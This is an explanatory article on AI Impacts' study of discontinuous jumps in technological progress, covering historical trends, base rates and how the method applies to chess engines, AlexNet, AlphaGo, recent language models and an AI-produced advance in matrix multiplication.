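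AI Impacts found that American cotton production had been rising just as fast before Whitney's cotton gin, and that people went on using other methods of ginning for at least sixty years. The usual story emphasizes the growth that followed the gin, which AI Impacts does not dispute. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Eli Whitney and the Cotton Gin* reports that American cotton exports rose from under 150,000 pounds before the gin to more than 18 million by the end of the century. The gin may have been necessary for the growth to continue, which a search for sudden jumps would not detect. *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South*, an abstract for a 2026 meeting of the American Historical Association, observes that very few historians have seriously studied the gin itself, so there is little expert work to check these findings against.

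The printing press came closest to a jump. The real price of books in England fell sharply after its introduction. But a similarly large fall had occurred not long before, apparently when paper replaced parchment, so the later fall was not unusual in the short record. The team also had little confidence in the price data.

The number of books produced contains jumps of more than a century's worth of progress, including one after the printing press. But the series has only one figure for every fifty or hundred years, so ordinary variation can easily put a point a century ahead of the trend, and the jump after the press was not much bigger than others in nearby centuries. The growth rate changed more clearly, with the doubling time for book production falling from 104 years to 43.

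Several less famous candidates also showed no jumps. Breech-loading rifles did not raise the firing rate of guns, because other guns could already fire about as fast. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) reports no jumps in how much information cables and other media could carry, or how far, between 1840 and 2015. According to a January 2023 note, the page contains uncorrected errors, though the project does not expect them to change that conclusion. The two AI trends in the sample, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jumps either.

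### Which measures jumped most

The researchers sorted the trends by subject (basic physical quantities, products, whole industries, or society at large) and by how closely the measure matched what people were trying to achieve. A "feature" is desirable but far from the whole goal, like the size of a ship. A "performance" measure is roughly what the thing is for, like how much cotton a worker can clean in a day. A "value" measure also takes cost into account.

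| Type of measure | Trends | Trends with a jump | Jumps | Jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 13 | 73 | 4.6 |
| Technical features | 8 | 4 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| All other types | 8 | 1 | 5 | 0.6 |

Product features averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. For large jumps, the averages were 2.0 and 0.3. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers a possible explanation. When people care a lot about a measure, they look for ways to improve it and usually find many small ones. Progress on the measures that matter most would then be fairly smooth, while a neglected feature could jump whenever someone happened to need more of it.

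Atlantic crossings weakly support this. Shipping companies valued the Blue Riband, and the record rose in small steps while they competed for it. Airlines seem to have cared less about the record. The fastest crossing by a subsonic airliner came in 1979, in a plane from 1965, and the captain's account suggests the crew hadn't planned it long in advance.

There are also more mundane explanations. Features are easier to measure than value, so the researchers had a better chance of finding jumps in them. All three value measures were hard to get data for, and none showed a jump. People may also notice jumps in products more easily, and so have suggested trends in which they had already seen one.

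Repetition also inflates the average. Four overlapping series on the heights of structures and buildings account for 25 of the 73 jumps in product features, and the Empire State Building appears in all four. The share of trends with any jump is less affected by this, and it was still considerably higher for product features (13 of 16) than for the rest (7 of 22).

Most of the jumps occurred after 1800, but most of the record-keeping did too. Jumps don't seem to have become more frequent since then. Of the nine events since 1900 that produced a robust jump of any size, seven happened by 1960.

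Grace said the team had mostly not investigated these patterns in depth. She left several related questions open, including whether effort makes progress smoother, whether fundamental science makes it more abrupt, and whether inventions that people consider important are more likely to be jumps. Her list of patterns also contains some slips. For example, she lists Brunel's involvement as a pattern and credits him with designing HMS *Warrior*, but the project's own page on ships connects the ship with his collaborator John Scott Russell.

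Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress at some point, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. This pattern has the most practical importance, though she said it needed checking. If the link is real, someone who has just seen a jump should expect unusually fast progress to follow. For example, according to Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT in 1945 and 5 million times as powerful by 1960. Explosive power doubled about every 18 months in that period, after centuries of doubling about every 600 years. Records for flight airspeed rose by 16 miles an hour each year before the Fairey Delta 2, and by 129 a year afterward.

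Grace called this "a quick observation" and warned that the counts might be slightly wrong. Some of the link would also be expected even if no single advance was unusually large, because the method can count a change of pace as a jump, especially when the records are far apart. Suppose superconductors had simply switched from gaining 0.41 kelvin a year to gaining 5.7, the average rate that AI Impacts calculated for the period after 1986. One year at the new pace would equal about 14 years at the old one, so the first annual record would count as a jump of 13 years.

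The faster pace that follows a jump does not always last. At ordinary pressure, the superconducting temperature record kept climbing for about six years after the 1987 jump and reached 133 kelvin in 1993. It then stayed there for more than 30 years, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*. The science writer Viktor Holm reports that Ching-Wu Chu and Liangzi Deng raised it to 151 kelvin in work published in March 2026.

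## What the historical sample says about how likely jumps are

AI Impacts wanted its search to provide a base rate, but the 14 large, robust jumps in 38 trends can't be read directly as one. The researchers went looking for trends that jumped, and AI Impacts calls the collection "heavily skewed" toward them. It wanted to learn roughly how easy large jumps are to find and when they tend to happen. It didn't try to measure how often they happen in a well-defined class of technologies, partly because good data are so rare.

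The older data bias the results in the other direction. They lower any rate per year because they add thousands of years to the record and almost no accepted jumps. Records from before 1800 are usually too sparse to establish a robust jump. Columbus's second voyage, for example, comes out 1,465 years ahead of the trend in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, but Grace rejected it because there was hardly any earlier trend to compare it with.

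The number of large jumps also depends on Grace's judgment of which ones are robust. Accepting every large jump that the calculation found would nearly triple the number, but would raise the share of trends with at least one only from 32% to 39%.

AI Impacts suggests treating its figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The data don't quite support even that, because the team followed some trends only briefly (for example, image recognition for two years) and could have missed jumps outside those periods.

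### Four base rates from the same data

The project calculated several rates for large, robust jumps, and they answer different questions.

| Rate | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps per year, averaged over trends | 0.1% | How likely is a jump in a given year? |
| Share of new data points | 1.4% | When a new record arrives, how likely is it to be a jump? |
| Share of total progress | 14% | How likely is a technology to pass a given level of performance during a jump? |
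| Share of trends with at least one | 32% | How likely is a jump somewhere in the stretch of history examined? |

Suppose someone wants to know the chance of at least one such jump in a technology over the next twenty years. If every year carries the same independent risk, the yearly rate gives:

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

If the technology gets one new data point each year, the data-point rate gives:

1 − 0.986²⁰ ≈ 25%

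The answers differ so much because most of the historical trends got new data points far less than once a year. Dividing one rate by the other suggests about one point every 14 years, a rough estimate, since both rates are averages over very different trends.

The data-point rate gives unrealistically high forecasts when records arrive quickly. With a new point every month, it would put the chance of a jump within twenty years at 97%, even though measuring a technology more often can't make it jump. The yearly rate is safer for a forecast over a fixed period, but it may be too low for a modern technology because the average gives every series equal weight, however many years it covers. The superconductor series has one large, robust jump in about 80 years, which is more than 1% a year, while the series for the tallest structure has one in about 12,000 years, or less than 0.01% a year.

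Adding all the years together instead of averaging over trends gives an even lower rate of about 0.02% a year, apparently counting jumps of every size. Ancient history dominates that figure, since the altitude series alone starts around 350,000 BC.

The 14% figure is much higher than the yearly rate because a large jump makes so much progress at once. Any milestone set between the best chemical explosive and the atomic bomb, for example, would have been reached in a jump. The 14% figure is therefore the most relevant of the four to whether AI will reach human level in a jump, as long as human level is just another point on the scale. But it is an average across trends that differed widely. Large, robust jumps supplied 38% of all progress in the trends that had them and none in the rest.

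The 32% figure is the hardest to use because it doesn't refer to any fixed length of time, but it does help in judging whether a trend that has jumped once is likely to jump again. Of the 12 trends with a large, robust jump, only two had a second, and both were records for crossing the Atlantic. Of the 20 trends with a jump of any kind, 14 had more than one. Smaller and less certain jumps seem to cluster, perhaps because an uneven trend keeps producing them, but the large, robust ones show no sign of this.

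### How the fitted curve decides the verdict

These rates all depend on the curves the researchers drew through past progress. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere used two methods to measure advances in how quickly people could travel around the world. The first assumes that travelers save the same number of days each year. The second uses logarithms, so that each halving of the time counts as the same amount of progress.

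| Change | Year | Jump, equal savings (years) | Jump, logarithms (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two expeditions to later ones | 1586 | 203 | 240 |
| Expeditions to liners and trains | 1870 | 740 | 1,986 |
| Ships to aircraft | 1931 | 11 | 40.5 |
| Military aircraft to Yuri Gagarin's spaceflight | 1961 | 1 | 27.5 |

Gagarin's flight is a moderate jump by the second method but not a jump by the first. Sempere concluded that whether a point counts as a discontinuity depends on the model used to extrapolate. He thought the straight line was the less natural fit, since it would soon have predicted negative journey times. His data are good only from 1870 to 1961, so he was most confident about the jump in 1931.

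For AI Impacts' rising trends, an exponential curve gives smaller jumps than a straight line. His results show the opposite, because the measure is a time that shrinks. Repeated halving saves fewer days at each step, so an exponential curve predicts less progress than a straight line, and the same achievement is further ahead of the forecast.

The *Great Eastern* is the most extreme case in AI Impacts' own collection, since its lead of about 400 years shrinks to 11 in tonnage and 13 in weight on a hyperbolic trend. AI Impacts fitted the hyperbola to tonnage with this formula, where c and d are constants:

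tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

On this curve, one divided by the cube of the tonnage falls in a straight line, so the predicted tonnage becomes infinite when the line reaches zero. Measured against the same curve, HMS *Warrior*'s lead is nine years instead of 77.

Reclassifying the *Great Eastern* would cut the number of large, robust events from ten to nine, and the share of trends with such a jump from 32% to 26%. Adding the two older bridges that Grace left out would raise the number of events but not the share of trends, because the bridge series already has such a jump.

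Outright mistakes matter less. AI Impacts warns that its data probably contain many minor errors, judging by how often it has found and corrected them, and several remain on its pages. Grace's 2020 post starts with 37 trends and ends with 38. The project's main page dates the printing press to 1492, about forty years too late. The page on ship size refers to ten jumps in naval tonnage but lists eleven in a table. None of these errors affects the base rates much. Twelve trends are 32% of either 37 or 38, and the correct date for the press falls between the same two data points on book production as 1492 does.

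### Why Grace raised her estimate

In February 2018, AI Impacts published a page that described the chance of a large jump in any technology as an "extremely low base rate". By April 2020, Grace thought jumps, especially large ones, were more common than she had believed, though still not that common.

She gave two reasons. Early in the project, people had made few promising suggestions, and many of those turned out not to be jumps, which she took as a sign that jumps were rare. Later the team received better suggestions and also found jumps in places where it wasn't especially looking for them, so she decided that the early search had been ineffective. The second reason was that the team's more systematic methods picked up many departures from trend that nobody would notice by eye, though she was less sure how important those were.

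The first reason is stronger. The second mostly adds to the count of jumps that she didn't consider robust, so it shouldn't much change estimates of how likely large, clear jumps are.

AI Impacts revised the 2018 page in May 2020, about six weeks after Grace's post, and kept the phrase "extremely low base rate". The two statements are compatible, because jumps can have a very low chance of 0.1% a year and still account for a sizeable share of all progress, 14%.

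### A sample that nobody chose for its jumps

Sempere later tried to avoid the selection problem. For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He read briefly about each one, usually in its Wikipedia article, and judged whether it had developed abruptly. He decided that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. He judged that 12 of the 50, or 24%, had a big one.

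Sempere's sample is fairer than AI Impacts', but he measured the jumps less rigorously. He didn't calculate how many years ahead of trend each technology was, and he suspected that his interest in jumps made him too ready to see them. He also assumed that a closer look would confirm about a third of his 12 big cases as large and robust. That leaves four in 50, or 8%, rounded up to roughly 10%.

A member of the AI Impacts team explained in a comment how the two samples fit together. The project started with all technologies, narrowed them to those someone had suggested, and then to those that still looked promising after some quick research. Of this last group, 32% turned out to have a large, robust jump. Sempere had in effect estimated the share of all technologies that would reach that group, at 24%. Multiplying the two figures gives about 8%, which is probably the best single estimate for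 an ordinary technology over its whole history. This estimate is not independent confirmation of AI Impacts' work, since it uses the project's own 32%.

The commenter also suspected that broad categories such as robotics were more likely to contain a jump than narrow ones such as condoms. Sempere checked his list and found big jumps in 24% of each group, though broad categories had more medium-sized jumps.

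Sempere also estimated a yearly rate. He left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the start of a technology if that was later, and found that the big jumps took an average of 88 years to arrive. That is about 1% a year for a technology that has one at some point. He expected only about 10% of technologies to have a large, robust jump, so the overall rate is about 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' rate. The match depends heavily on the starting date. If he includes printing and counts from the first mention of each technology, the average wait is 1,055 years and the overall rate is 0.01% a year.

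Another commenter objected to the whole exercise, arguing that a historian who digs enough can find intermediate steps behind almost anything and call it continuous, but that this doesn't help people who never saw those steps. The commenter gave the example of how the Aztecs experienced the growth of large ships. Sempere answered that he had not searched that hard for intermediate steps, and that he had counted radar as a jump even though engineers improved it through several versions. The objection still applies to AI Impacts' measurements, which record how far an advance departed from a trend but not how many people were following the trend.

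The same discussion includes an example of how hard it is for an advance in a fast-moving field to qualify as a jump. A commenter considered a secret American AI project costing about $1 trillion, when the largest known projects cost around $100 million. At the rate developers were then scaling up AI training, the project would have been less than four years ahead of trend, too little to count as even a moderate jump.

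Sempere brought up his sample again in a comment on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, pointing out that his rate for big jumps was much higher than the 5% mentioned throughout that debate. However, his 24% covers the whole history of a technology and includes many cases that might not prove to be big jumps if measured.

### Research from 2025 and 2026

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites AI Impacts' study in arguing that large jumps are rare in domains where people have worked hard to improve performance. It also gives a general reason to expect this. If a technology needs solutions to several subproblems at once, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If solutions can substitute for each other, total progress is a sum of many partly independent contributions, which tends to be smoother than its parts.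 This fits AI Impacts' finding of fewer jumps in measures of overall performance, although that comparison includes only six trends for product performance.

Newer studies have far more data but measure something slightly different. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) analyzed 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks in nine domains, including superconductors, protein structures, AI benchmarks and Formula 1 racing. It counted any improvement on the best previous result, however small, as a record, and measured time in attempts instead of years.

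If every attempt were a random draw from the same pool, the hundredth would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of being the best so far, and a thousand attempts would produce only about seven records. If every attempt had the same chance of setting a record, records would accumulate in proportion to attempts. In all nine domains, records accumulated at a rate between these two. They also came in bursts, and the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next was likely to take.

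Yin and Wang explain this with a model in which people either start over with a new solution or improve one component of the best existing one. A successful improvement lets them move on to another component, which may offer more easy gains, so one record tends to lead to others until those gains run out. This makes progress somewhat predictable in the short term but much less so in the long term, because early luck compounds and similar tasks end up with very different amounts of progress.

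The worked example above assumes that the chance of a jump is the same every year. If large jumps behave like Yin and Wang's records, the chance should instead be higher soon after an advance and lower after a long period without one. Grace's observation that jumps often coincide with a change of pace is compatible with this. But most records are small, so extending the pattern to jumps of a hundred years is a guess.

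In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used about 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogs. For each capability, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked the level reached by the best 1% of products. They counted a rise of more than about 26% since the previous usable year as a substantial advance. In 29 capabilities they selected by hand, 49 of 63 runs of such advances lasted only one year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year supplied an average of 79% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

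That second figure is less dramatic than it sounds. Every period starts with a year chosen for its large gain, so the first year's share would be high even if gains were unrelated from year to year. An advance also doesn't have to be ahead of trend to count, since 26% is less than one year's normal progress for anything that doubles every two years. The study is good evidence that progress in components comes in lumps, but it provides little evidence of how often a technology jumps a century ahead.

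In a wider set of 204 capabilities, M'Hamdi and Jeong found 270 advances in 2,449 yearly observations, or about 11%. They then tried to predict which years would have one. A simple model used only the history of the best products, and a second model added 20 measures of the market, such as competition between manufacturers. The second model did worse in 15 of the 19 years tested. When the second model estimated a 30 to 40% chance of an advance, one followed only 10% of the time. These market measures didn't help predict advances, though better market data might.

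No large study has yet applied AI Impacts' definition to trends chosen at random. In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) proposes a way to detect accelerating progress in AI but has tested it only on simulated data.

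## Whether chess programs, AlexNet, AlphaGo and recent models were jumps

Two of the 38 trends that AI Impacts measured, the strength of chess programs and the accuracy of image recognition, are about AI itself. Neither contains a jump of ten years or more. The chess record is much better evidence because it covers 34 years, while the image record covers only two.

The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays chess programs against one another on standard hardware and publishes ratings based on thousands of games. It uses the Elo scale, on which the gap between two players' ratings determines how much the stronger one should score:

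expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

A draw counts as half a win, so a player rated 200 points higher should score about 76%.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the best program's rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, using Wikipedia figures that the team did not verify. The ratings rise in a roughly straight line. The largest departure from it is a four-year jump in 2008. On its page about AGI, AI Impacts dates the same jump to 2007 and estimates it at a little over five years, about half the size of a moderate jump.

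The association moved some programs from computers with a 1.2 GHz processor to 2.4 GHz machines with eight times the memory at about the same time as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, overtook Rybka 2.3.1. In a 2013 report, Grace compared the bump with two other rating lists that kept their old hardware. Those lists also jumped, but by roughly 120 points less. The average program on the Swedish list gained about 120 points at the time. So the new computers seem to explain about 120 points of the bump, and better software the rest.

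IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but the Swedish ratings kept rising at their usual pace. This is partly because Deep Blue was a purpose-built machine, while the Swedish list covers programs on standard hardware.

Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) used a similar straight line to argue that exponential growth in computing power and algorithms can produce slower growth in performance. Some readers objected that a steady rise in Elo is really an exponential improvement. They have a point, since every 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten. But adding the same number of points each year is equivalent to multiplying the odds by the same factor each year, so a new record jumps equally far ahead of the trend under either description.

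### AlexNet and the two-year trend

ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs. An annual contest that began in 2010 used it to test how well programs could name what a picture showed, with five guesses per picture. Every team in the first two years got at least 25% of the pictures wrong. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, got 16.4% wrong, and its success is often credited with starting the current era of AI.

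AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet was three years ahead of trend if the error rate was falling in a straight line. But cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% is presumably easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%, so the researchers also tried two scales that allow for this. AlexNet was four years ahead on the logarithm of the error rate and six years ahead on its reciprocal (one divided by the error rate).

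None of these numbers means much, because two earlier contests are the bare minimum for calculating a trend. AI Impacts calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". The winning error rates were 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, so the trend consists of a single improvement of 2.4 percentage points. If the 2011 winner had got 27% wrong, the same calculation on the reciprocal scale would put AlexNet about 14 years ahead instead of six, and it would have counted as a moderate jump.

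The estimate also depends slightly on which AlexNet entry is used. A variant of the model won the contest with an error rate of 15.3%, and using that figure would change the six years to about seven. The fairest conclusion is that AlexNet was a big improvement on the previous two years, but that two years are too few to establish the normal rate of progress in image recognition.

### AlphaGo

The board game Go was much harder for computers than chess because it has an enormous number of possible continuations and it is difficult to judge who is ahead. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, combined a search through possible moves with two neural networks, one to suggest promising moves and the other to estimate who was winning. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and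 colleagues, 2016) described this as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away".

That is a claim about what people expected, whereas AI Impacts measures jumps against past progress. The project has no official figure for AlphaGo because Go is not among its 21 case studies. The before-and-after ratings still show the size of the program's advance. The exact ratings below come from *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), and the approximate ones come from a DeepMind chart (2017).

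| Program | Match or announcement | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, a leading earlier program | before AlphaGo | about 1,900 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat Ke Jie | May 2017 | about 4,800 |
| AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games | October 2017 | 5,185 |

The first step is a gain of about 1,240 points. By the Elo formula, Crazy Stone should score less than 0.1% against a player that far above it. The gain would count as a ten-year jump only if Go programs had been improving by less than about 120 points a year.

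It is hard to tell whether these systems were jumps. For Go, David Fotland, who wrote an earlier program, warned that the early figures on programs' strength are poor because programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. For later programs, computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* tracks games between leading programs and rated humans, but cautions that the hardware varied widely. Programs at one event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors against Fan Hui less than a year later.

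Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, used DeepMind's own tests to examine how much of AlphaGo's lead came from this hardware. In those tests, extra hardware alone took the same program from amateur to professional strength. The smallest version used 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, and had a rating of around 2,200. The largest used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, and had a rating well above 3,000.

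Crazy Stone ran on slightly fewer than 48 ordinary processors and no graphics processors. On roughly similar hardware, AlphaGo was perhaps 300 points ahead of it. Brundage considered this a slight lead, and thought the newest version of another program, Zen, might have closed it. "Slight" seems to understate the lead a little, since a player 300 points behind should score only about 15%. AlphaGo also didn't need a huge cluster to dominate other programs. According to Google Research's *AlphaGo*, a version on a single machine won all but one of 500 games against them, though that machine had eight graphics processors.

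DeepMind also put more people on the problem, with 15 to 20 working on AlphaGo and only one or two on Facebook's rival program. Both Facebook's program and Zen had recently improved quickly by adding neural networks, so the field was already speeding up before DeepMind announced its result. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend and predicted superhuman play within four years, which Brundage counted as one year off. Progress then slowed for a while, so someone extending the trend in early 2015 would probably have predicted a later date. Overall, Brundage estimated that AlphaGo may have been a few years ahead of schedule on reported performance, but that it wasn't obviously ahead at all after allowing for hardware, data and effort.

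These allowances are right for judging how much DeepMind's new algorithms achieved. They are less relevant to whether the record jumped, because a company can produce a jump by suddenly spending much more on an existing method. The Manhattan Project also spent far more than earlier explosives research, and AI Impacts still counts the atomic bomb as a jump.

A forecast for Atari games shows how much computing power can affect an apparent trend. Early in 2017, Brundage extended the past trend and predicted that by the end of the year the best system's median score across the games would be 300 to 500% of a professional game tester's. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), he counted the prediction as correct because the Ape-X system reached 434%. But Ape-X used far more computing power than earlier systems. The best system he knew of that used about as much as those earlier systems reached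 223%, which would have fallen short of the forecast.

AlphaGo continued to improve rapidly after its first version, gaining about 2,000 rating points in the two years from Fan to Zero. Under AI Impacts' rules, the researchers would soon have switched to a new, much steeper trend. AlphaGo may therefore resemble the superconductors and the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, which coincided with lasting changes in the pace of progress, but this is tentative because there is no good earlier trend for comparison.

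### AlphaZero

In December 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which used one general method to learn chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go by playing against itself. Some readers cited it to Princeton CITP as a counterexample to steady progress in chess. According to *truth from zero* (2017), AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, drew 72 and lost none.

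With draws counted as half a win, AlphaZero scored 64%, which corresponds to a lead of only about 100 Elo points. According to AI Impacts, the top rating on the Swedish list rose from 2,902 in 2006 to 3,558 in July 2020, or about 47 points a year. AlphaZero's lead was therefore worth about two years of ordinary progress in chess. This calculation is illustrative and isn't AI Impacts' own. It mixes different opponents and hardware, but these differences would have to distort the result about fivefold to turn it into a ten-year jump.

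AlphaZero was more unusual for its generality. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes earlier chess programs as highly tuned to chess and hard to adapt to other problems. AI Impacts said it had heard the claim that AlphaZero was a discontinuity in playing several games with the same system, but had not investigated it. It was also unsure whether anyone had cared enough about that measure to try to improve it. If nobody had, a sudden gain would be less surprising and would be weaker evidence that AGI will come in a jump.

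### How long AI took to cross the human range

In 2020 AI Impacts also estimated how long AI took to get from the level of a human beginner to above that of the best players. If AI tends to progress in jumps, it might cross this range almost at once.

| Task | Beginner level | Best human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
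| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft, a video game | about 1998 | about 2019 | about 21 |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The dates are imprecise. For chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes the starting point from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, but the team could not find the graph's sources. The end point is the year when a program on the Swedish list was first rated above every human. Using Deep Blue's victory instead would shorten the period to 40 years.

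The end point in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* is also awkward, because the program Chinook became champion in 1994 without ever beating Marion Tinsley, who withdrew after six draws because he had pancreatic cancer. Grace (2020) considered 2017 a reasonable end point in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, because AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player that May, and a new version in October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) measures progress only up to a high professional level.

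Image recognition stands out, but its human range is unusually narrow. People don't compete at labeling photographs, so there is no equivalent of a chess grandmaster. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set the beginner level by having five people try the task, apparently including members of the team. Their accuracy ranged from 74 to 89%, with a median of 81%. The top of the range is one trained annotator who got 5.1% wrong. Someone with lifelong practice and the incentive of a large prize might have done better, and AI would then have taken longer to catch up. Programs had also been classifying images for at least 14 years before they reached the beginner level.

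Grace had already published similar evidence by 2017. The post *where the falling einstein meets the rising mouse*, from that year, says its author had believed that AI would pass very quickly from the level of the least capable humans to that of the most capable, but was persuaded by Grace's evidence for decades of gradual improvement, which it called "overall very convincing". The post also called AlphaGo "a pretty big leap" after gradual progress.

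This exception matters because an average over thirty years can hide a jump at the end. Go programs took most of that time to progress from beginner to amateur level. In 2015 the best ones still played at the level of strong amateurs, and by 2017 AlphaGo was beating the best player in the world. Someone watching for AI to overtake professionals would have had about two years' warning, perhaps less. Brundage suggested that if DeepMind had attempted the project ten or twenty years later, with the hardware of that time, the same algorithms might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one leap.

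### Recent models on the same measure

Since 2020, general-purpose language models have largely replaced game-playing programs as the focus of AI research. The research group Epoch AI combines many of the tests for these models into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

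Applying AI Impacts' formula gives:

5 points ÷ 14 points a year ≈ 0.36 years, or about four months

The jump is even smaller than this after subtracting the time since the previous record. Epoch AI noted that the score was above the earlier trend, but the release hardly counts as a jump by AI Impacts' standard.

Almost no advance in the field could be large enough to appear in the results. A ten-year jump would require a gain of 140 points, from 169 to 309, and a large jump would require 1,400. A model released two years ahead of trend would be an extraordinary event for everyone using or regulating AI, but the method would record it as a two-year jump and leave it out of the results.

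METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates how long a software task a model can complete half the time, measured by the time a skilled person needs for it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. The best model at the time could complete tasks of about an hour. Three more doublings by the end of 2026 would bring that to a full working day, and the best models now often finish tasks at least that long.

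At one doubling every seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, a factor of roughly 145,000. For a jump that large, a model that could do one-hour tasks would have to be followed directly by one that could do 145,000-hour tasks, or about 70 years of full-time work. If the doubling time is four months, the factor is about a billion.

So the absence of ten-year jumps in recent AI is much weaker evidence of gradual change than the same absence in a field like bridge building. A forecaster who followed the trend could predict the dates correctly and still have very little time to react.

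### Whether abilities appear suddenly

A smooth overall score can also hide sudden changes in particular abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks, including arithmetic, on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

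Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness often comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model must produce an answer of ten symbols and gets credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each symbol right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of full credit is p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of a fully correct answer |
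|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

The model improves steadily in the first column and seems to acquire a new ability in the second. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, many of the sudden improvements became gradual.

Their argument explains many cases but probably not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) reports tasks on which models stayed at chance, even with smoother scoring, until their general skill at predicting text passed a certain level. The all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in practice, since a program with one wrong symbol may not run. The gradual measure helps people foresee an ability, as long as they know in advance which measure to follow.

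All these results also compare models of different sizes, while AI Impacts compares records at different dates. An ability that appears abruptly as models grow could still arrive gradually over the years if companies increased model size in small steps.

### A jump that AI produced in mathematics

AI can also cause a jump in another field without making one itself, and AI Impacts wanted to learn about such effects too. Matrix multiplication is a good recent example. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the usual way of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. Mathematicians have spent decades looking for methods with a lower exponent. Volker Strassen reduced it to about 2.807 in 1969, and Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd reached 2.3755 in 1990. Progress then nearly stopped, and by 2024 the record was 2.3713.

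In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated matrix multiplication method with an exponent of 2.25. Andreas Maier (2026) reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the company followed it in November with a proof that no method can do better.

The improvement over the 2024 record is about 0.121. The size of the jump depends almost entirely on where the past trend begins. The following illustrative calculation uses AI Impacts' formula for linear growth and subtracts the two years between 2024 and 2026.

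| Start of the trend | Exponent then | Average fall per year to 2024 | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.807 | 0.0079 | 13 years |
| 1986 | 2.479 | 0.0028 | 41 years |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 0.00012 | about 1,000 years |

Starting the trend four years later, at Coppersmith and Winograd's record instead of just before it, makes the jump more than twenty times as large. AI Impacts would probably use the slow trend, because by early 2026 improvements had been tiny for more than three decades. Even on the most cautious of the three trends, the result is a moderate jump.

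For comparison, multiplying matrices with a million rows and columns would take about a fifth as many steps with the new exponent as with the old one, ignoring constant factors, which can be large enough to make such methods impractical. This fivefold improvement equals a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate because progress had almost stopped, whereas a ten-year jump in METR's measure would require a 145,000-fold improvement.

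One possible explanation is that AI had been getting steadily better at mathematics for years without affecting this record, because no system was yet good enough to beat the specialists. Once a system could beat them, much of that accumulated progress would then have shown up in the record at once, as progress in aircraft did in 1919. If so, gradual progress in AI could produce abrupt progress in many fields where human effort had stalled. A single example picked for being dramatic can't show how often that will happen.

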